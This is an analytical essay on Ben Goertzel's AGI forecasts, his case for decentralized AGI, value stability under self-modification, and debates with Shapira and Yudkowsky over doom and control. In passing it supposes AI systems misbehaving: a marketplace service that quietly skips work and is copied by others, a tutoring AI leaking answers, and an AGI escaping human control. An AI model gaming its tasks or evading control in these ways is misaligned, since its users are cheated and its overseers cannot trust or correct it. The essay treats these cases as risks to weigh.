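| October 2025, Istanbul | Two to 15 years, with 10 to 15 being pessimistic | 2027 to 2040 | Broad, adaptable intelligence like a person's |
| May 2026, Shapira | 2029 | 2027 to 2032 | Human-level AGI |

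His central date has hardly changed since Panama. The forecast of one to three years stands out, but it is for an easier target, since an AI could generalize beyond its training and still be far less able than a very smart person. He was also speaking at a cryptocurrency conference about what his own side could launch. Later that year he gave the Istanbul audience a range of two to 15 years, which is so wide that it will be difficult to prove wrong. None of the five forecasts had reached its end date by December 2026.

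At the Panama summit, Goertzel gave three reasons for his dates, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. The first was the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 extrapolated from the growth of computing power that an ordinary computer would have roughly the capacity of a human brain by 2029. Kurzweil assumed that software would catch up. The second reason was the rapid improvement of LLMs, and the third was Goertzel's own progress on Hyperon. Goertzel added that he could be wrong, and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something".

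The 2029 date looks good so far. Shapira recalled that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI around 2050 until LLMs began to improve quickly, and that many now give dates close to 2029. Most of the credit for the date belongs to Kurzweil, as Goertzel readily says. But the date doesn't support Hyperon over its rivals. Goertzel accepts that Kurzweil's curve would fit equally well if someone reached AGI by scaling up LLMs.

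### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Kurzweil put the singularity, when machine intelligence far outgrows human intelligence, in 2045. Goertzel thinks it will come much sooner. In Panama he said that a "radically superhuman" AI could follow human-level AGI within a few years. By 2026 he expected a significantly superhuman system six to twelve months after human-level AGI, and one far beyond that after another year or two. He defines superintelligence as an AI that surpasses the whole human species together.

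Goertzel argues that AGI differs from earlier inventions, such as the aeroplane, because an AGI as able as a good engineer could work on its own successor. He thinks today's software is so wasteful that an AGI could make itself 10 to 100 times more efficient by rewriting its code. Over the next year or two, it could adapt chip factories to its needs and gain perhaps another factor of 100. By his estimate, these steps would together make it 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient before anyone had invented a new kind of hardware.

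Even so, a system that runs 1,000 times more efficiently might not be more intelligent. It could work 1,000 times faster or run 1,000 copies of itself, like an enormous research staff, and still fail to have ideas that no human could have. Goertzel also told Shapira that researchers probably need very large numbers of machines just to run the experiments that lead to better learning algorithms. An AGI would presumably need these machines too, and they take time to build.

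Goertzel expects months instead of a week because he thinks the AGI might be cautious. He compared it to a person who could upgrade his brain with a soldering iron and would be careful about where to put it. His argument depends on the AGI's temperament, which nobody can yet predict.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". If they were right, AGI came a few months before the earliest date Goertzel gave in Panama, was built around an LLM, and came from one of the companies he hoped to beat.

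The AGI Society published its comparison of Astra with the proposed tests on 10 September. Goertzel, who leads the society, has a stake in the answer because his plan would have failed if Huang was right. The society's main objection to the two claims is still sound. Neither man gave a definition or a test, and researchers have never agreed on one. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term has slipped since it appeared only in technical papers.

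The society's figures are impressive but uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A low score on a hard test does not show that a model is worse than a person, because most people would get almost nothing right on FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar environments, is more useful because it includes a human baseline. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

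Some proposed tests require quite different things, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or holding down ordinary jobs. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. The society found that nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the abilities researchers have proposed. It also declined to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a stronger internal model at OpenAI. That is fair when judging the claim about Astra, but the stronger model matters more in judging whether anyone has built AGI.

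There is a serious case that Astra is at least as good as a person at most intellectual work done on a computer. Goertzel would probably still object to its design. In May he told Shapira that he did not expect AGI to come from models whose makers freeze them after training, because a brain keeps learning as it works. But his 2024 definition was about matching a very smart person, and a frozen model falls short of that only if freezing stops it from doing something such a person can do.

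OpenAI's Sam Altman had gone further than Huang in July by claiming that the singularity had arrived, as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) disagreed in late November, because human researchers still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies. AI had shortly before helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood for 167 years. Goertzel's fast climb to superintelligence begins when humans no longer have to choose the problems or supply the first strategies. If Huang dated AGI correctly, Goertzel's six to twelve months will end between March and September 2027. If there is no significantly superhuman system by then, at least one of the two men will have been wrong.

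## The likelihood of doom and whether decentralization lowers it, 2025 to 2026

In their May 2026 debate, Shapira asked Goertzel for his P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Goertzel answered "π percent", or about 3.14%, because pi is "a very nice number". He didn't define doom or give a time frame. He doesn't think the question is very useful, since he knows of no rational way to estimate the answer.

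Some people who give serious numbers mean literal extinction and others mean something broader, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Shapira, who calls doom "a variable definition", told another guest that he roughly means "permanently extinguishing the future of humanity". Leading researchers' figures include 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Goertzel's π percent would be low by comparison if he meant it, but even that chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of about 250 million.

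Goertzel was more serious about the dangers of a world without AGI. Nuclear weapons already exist, advanced bioweapons may follow, and he doesn't trust some of the people in charge of them. He is somewhat convinced that a beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself. Shapira replied that the size of the other dangers matters. An 80% chance that they would end civilization by 2100 might justify a desperate gamble on AI, but a 10% chance would call for more caution. Goertzel wouldn't choose between the two figures and said that a calculation would not change what he does. This is hard to defend, because AGI lowers the total danger only if it removes more risk than it adds, and someone who can't estimate either amount has little basis for saying that it will.

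Goertzel claims that open, decentralized development makes a good outcome more likely, but he has never promised one. In *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, a mid-2025 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, he said humanity was taking a very high risk for a high reward. He feels optimistic from a personal or spiritual intuition, but finds tremendous uncertainty when he looks at the situation analytically.

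### Intelligence and values

Goertzel's fullest answer to the pessimists is his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He mainly objects that they treat intelligence as pure optimization, the search for whatever actions best achieve a fixed goal. Goertzel thinks real minds grow out of their bodies, experiences and relationships, and that a mind able to improve itself into a superintelligence would tend towards nuance. Such a mind could in theory understand the universe deeply and still pursue one psychopathic goal, but he sees no reason to expect that.

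He also accuses the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A commenter on the post pointed out that the book's claim covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". Goertzel wants to build AGI differently, so he may disagree with the book less than he thinks.

The main disagreement is over the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. For example, a programmer can reverse a chess program's scoring so that it plays to lose, and it will then be as skilful at losing as it was at winning. If a superintelligence works the same way, its intelligence does not guarantee that it will be kind.

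Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis is "very dishonest and misleading". He accepts that it is probably true in principle, but thinks what matters is which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely in practice, where a mind's goals are interwoven with the rest of it. In the 2025 reply, he points out that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals. He adds that developers can already influence LLMs' behaviour through training.

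Neither piece of evidence is strong. Mammals raise their young, which could explain much of their warmth, and an AI has no such history. The LLM example may even support the opposing view, because if training can give the same kind of model different values, its intelligence doesn't determine them.

Shapira separated three claims: that an intelligent AI with terrible values is possible, that such AIs make up a large share of all possible AIs, and that people will build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true, was unsure about the second, and agreed that the third is the one to worry about.

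Goertzel also said that a superintelligence might become compassionate even if it "starts off kind of nasty", but admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this. His case for decentralization depends on this doubt, because if intelligence reliably led to compassion, it would hardly matter whether an army or a charity built the first AGI. He worries about who owns it because he thinks an AGI that starts out badly could stay that way, and on that point he is closer to Yudkowsky than his reply suggests.

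Shapira then argued that AIs will rapidly get better at achieving goals, and that everyone lives "on the same game board", so one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that isn't what his life is about, and a superintelligence won't be playing a game against people either. This doesn't address Shapira's point, because a superintelligence could harm people without trying to beat them, just as a property developer with no interest in playground games can still replace the playground with a car park.

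### Keeping an AGI's values stable

Goertzel spent much of 2025 on the mathematics of whether an AI's goals survive when it rewrites itself. Let *v* stand for an AI's values and *f*(*v*) for the values it gives its next version. The values are stable, or at a "fixed point", if *f*(*v*) = *v*, as when a compassionate AI uses its own standards to choose a compassionate successor. AIs that start near this point and move towards it are in its "attractor basin", and Goertzel wants to build the first AGI well inside the basin.

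Goertzel says he convinced himself that this can work for an AI with enough computing power to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove it for a barely human-level AI, which can't model itself and the world as well. His mathematics is therefore weakest for the period he considers most dangerous, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when he expects people to try to use slightly superhuman systems for their own ends.

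For that period he relies on something more like parenting. On the podcast he credited Yudkowsky with the point that human values are too complex to write down as rules, and gave Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* as an illustration. Its robots have orders to guard people from harm, so they take away hammers and drug anyone who is upset about a break-up. Goertzel would give an AGI compassion as a top-level goal and a rule against changing its goals quickly or carelessly, then teach it by doing useful work with it. The Future of Life Institute also recorded him saying that an AGI's values should evolve in close contact with human values, which keep changing too.

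He told Shapira that this was probably not that hard, and that he had succeeded with his three adult children. When Shapira asked how much of their compassion was built in, Goertzel agreed that the capacity is built in and that designers would have to put it into an AGI. In May his team had not yet given OmegaClaw a sophisticated goal system, though it planned to by the end of the summer. The agent sometimes misread what its user wanted and did "the wrong dumb thing". Such mistakes are harmless in a weak system, but Goertzel was calling the problem manageable before he had tested his own solution.

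### Many owners

In the 2025 reply, Goertzel says people can still control three things, which are the AGI's design, its owners and its early uses. Decentralization mostly concerns the owners. His claim that having many owners makes a narrow purpose less likely is plausible for a goal like conquest, because someone who wanted to rule the world would struggle to win a vote among a million owners. It is less plausible for profit. A large listed company may have a million shareholders, and most of them want it to make money. Token holders also share an interest in a higher price.

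Even good decisions by members may not shape what an AI learns, because much of its behaviour comes from its training data and from what its makers reward. Members could vote for compassion by a huge majority while a small team chose the data and the rewards. SingularityNET's token holders had no say in Hyperon's research in 2024. For the vote to matter, members would have to decide what the system trains on and be able to check that the training worked.

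They would also have to agree on values. Goertzel said on the podcast that his mother is gay and that people he likes in Ethiopian villages believe gay people will burn in hell. He asked whose values an AGI should follow when people differ so much. His answer is an informal participatory democracy. A network would at least include more people's views than a company's board does, but a majority can be cruel, and he offered no guarantee that the result would be right.

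More owners also make it harder to slow down. Goertzel thinks the responsible way to go from AGI to superintelligence is probably in small steps, with time to see how each one turns out. Every party with an AGI would have to agree to this. He said the members of a decentralized network won't vote to go slowly if they think a centralized rival that wants to jail the network's developers is going fast. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up or slow down AI progress for everyone, he chose to double the speed, because he expected his own group to win anyway. Doubling the speed would also halve the time anyone has to learn how to control the results.

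Goertzel proposes to end the race by having an open network reach AGI first and attract so many resources that nobody else can catch up. The first AGI could then design provably secure computer systems and help governments monitor whether everyone is following the safety rules. The plan is coherent, but it gives one system an unbeatable lead. Goertzel would not trust a company with such a lead, so the plan depends on the network's governance being as good as he hopes.

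### Open code and open models

Goertzel's second argument rests on the security record of open-source software. A well-known test of that record is OpenSSL, an open-source program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 its developers fixed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon had found the flaw independently, but it had been in released code since 2012. After the fix was released, attackers used the flaw against sites that had not yet installed the new version.

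The episode supports Goertzel up to a point, because outsiders could inspect the code and get it repaired. It also shows that code can be public without anyone having found its worst flaws. OpenSSL is much easier to inspect than a modern AI. Goertzel told Shapira that an agent like OmegaClaw takes only about two hundred lines of code, which a programmer could read in an afternoon. But much of the agent's behaviour comes from an LLM with billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Hyperon's knowledge graph may make inspection easier, but a company could use the same design in a closed system.

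Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, are also harder to fix. Website owners want to install security fixes, but someone using an AI to break into computers has no reason to install an update that stops it. Developers also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Keeping an AGI closed would not remove this danger. Goertzel said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that secrets in AI don't last long because companies hire away each other's researchers. Still, keeping an AGI secret for a year would give people time to prepare that an open release would not. That time could matter a great deal, since Goertzel told Shapira that even an AI below human level could kill everybody if someone connected it to the wrong weapons.

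### Early work and networks of agents

Goertzel's third argument is that an AGI will learn better values if its first work is in education, healthcare and science. This fits his view of parenting, and hospitals are a more sensible place to start than missile systems, but the work doesn't teach compassion by itself. A tutoring system rewarded for exam results might learn to help children or to leak the answers. An open network also has no obvious way to keep its AGI in hospitals and schools, because anyone can take a copy and give it other work. Goertzel also expects terrorism and "fascist crackdowns" if AI destroys jobs in countries that can't afford to support the unemployed, and he worries that an AGI would develop in those conditions.

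A decentralized AGI may also learn from other AIs. In the marketplace that SingularityNET hopes will grow into a general intelligence, AI services pay each other tokens for work. Suppose a translation service skips every tenth page and its customers don't notice. It does less work for the same pay, so other services that learn from what earns the most might copy it.

No central operator could remove the cheats, although the reputation system SingularityNET was working on in 2024 might expose them if enough honest services took part. A company running a thousand agents in its own data centre could have the same problem, but it could shut them all down.

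Goertzel expects superintelligences to cooperate in what he calls a "mindplex", a group more unified than a human society but less so than a single mind. Yudkowsky coined the word for him. AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly, and Goertzel argues that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who hide things from each other. Even if that is true, a group can cooperate well at something harmful, and Goertzel accepted that there could be a "malevolent mindplex".

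A network of minds can also have a single owner. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's new institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. They think people will have to learn to govern such societies. If they are right, Google could own an AGI that takes the form Goertzel predicted in the 1990s.

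### Concentrated power and the Sanders plan

Good evidence supports Goertzel's belief that control of AI is concentrated. In June 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a half share of the largest American AI companies. His office valued that share at $7 trillion and said that fewer than a dozen "oligarchs" were deciding the future of the technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump said the same month that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A few executives and one government could soon share a financial interest in the most powerful AI systems.

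People outside Goertzel's circle also worry about centralized AI. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay prompted by a conversation with Sam Altman, credits the success of the United States to checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been good people. Its author wants developers to spread AI's power from the start and warns that we "may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means".

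Concentrated ownership could lead to a catastrophe in which the AGI works perfectly and obeys a tyrant. Decentralization directly addresses that danger because no single person could command the AGI. It does much less to address Yudkowsky's concern, which is an AGI that humans cannot control at all. Goertzel connects the two dangers by arguing that selfish owners will create selfish AGIs. That is plausible, but the evidence that a few people control AI does not show that their systems are more likely to escape control than an open network's would be.

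Sen. Bernie Sanders starts from much the same complaint as Goertzel. He argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth and have a say in what happens next. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposed a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in stock. The public would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, with power to block harmful decisions. Under the bill he introduced on 18 June, a seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

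Goertzel objected to the plan that June. A month earlier he had told Shapira that he feared Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling an early AGI for geopolitical ends, and had called a benevolent, democratic world government a pleasant idea for science fiction. The same fear applies to a commission whose members the president nominates. Common Dreams reported that even Sanders, asked about Trump's interest in government stakes, told reporters he did not have great confidence that Trump would do the right thing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also opposed the bill, though he acknowledged that it appealed even to conservatives (Ma, 2026).

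Owning half of a company's shares would let the government block its decisions, but not necessarily run it. By Goertzel's reasoning, two owners with different interests should be safer than one. But their interests might converge. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a government that owns AI shares would have reasons to remove regulations and suppress competition, because both would raise the value of its holding. *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests a possible benefit, that public ownership might make companies give more weight to AI's risks.

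Sanders's plan, unlike Goertzel's, also includes an authority that could order the companies to stop. Sanders said in June that Americans must be able to slow AI down. By September he was calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Goertzel would consider that power dangerous in the hands of the wrong president. An open network would keep running whoever won the election, even if its AGI had started to go wrong.
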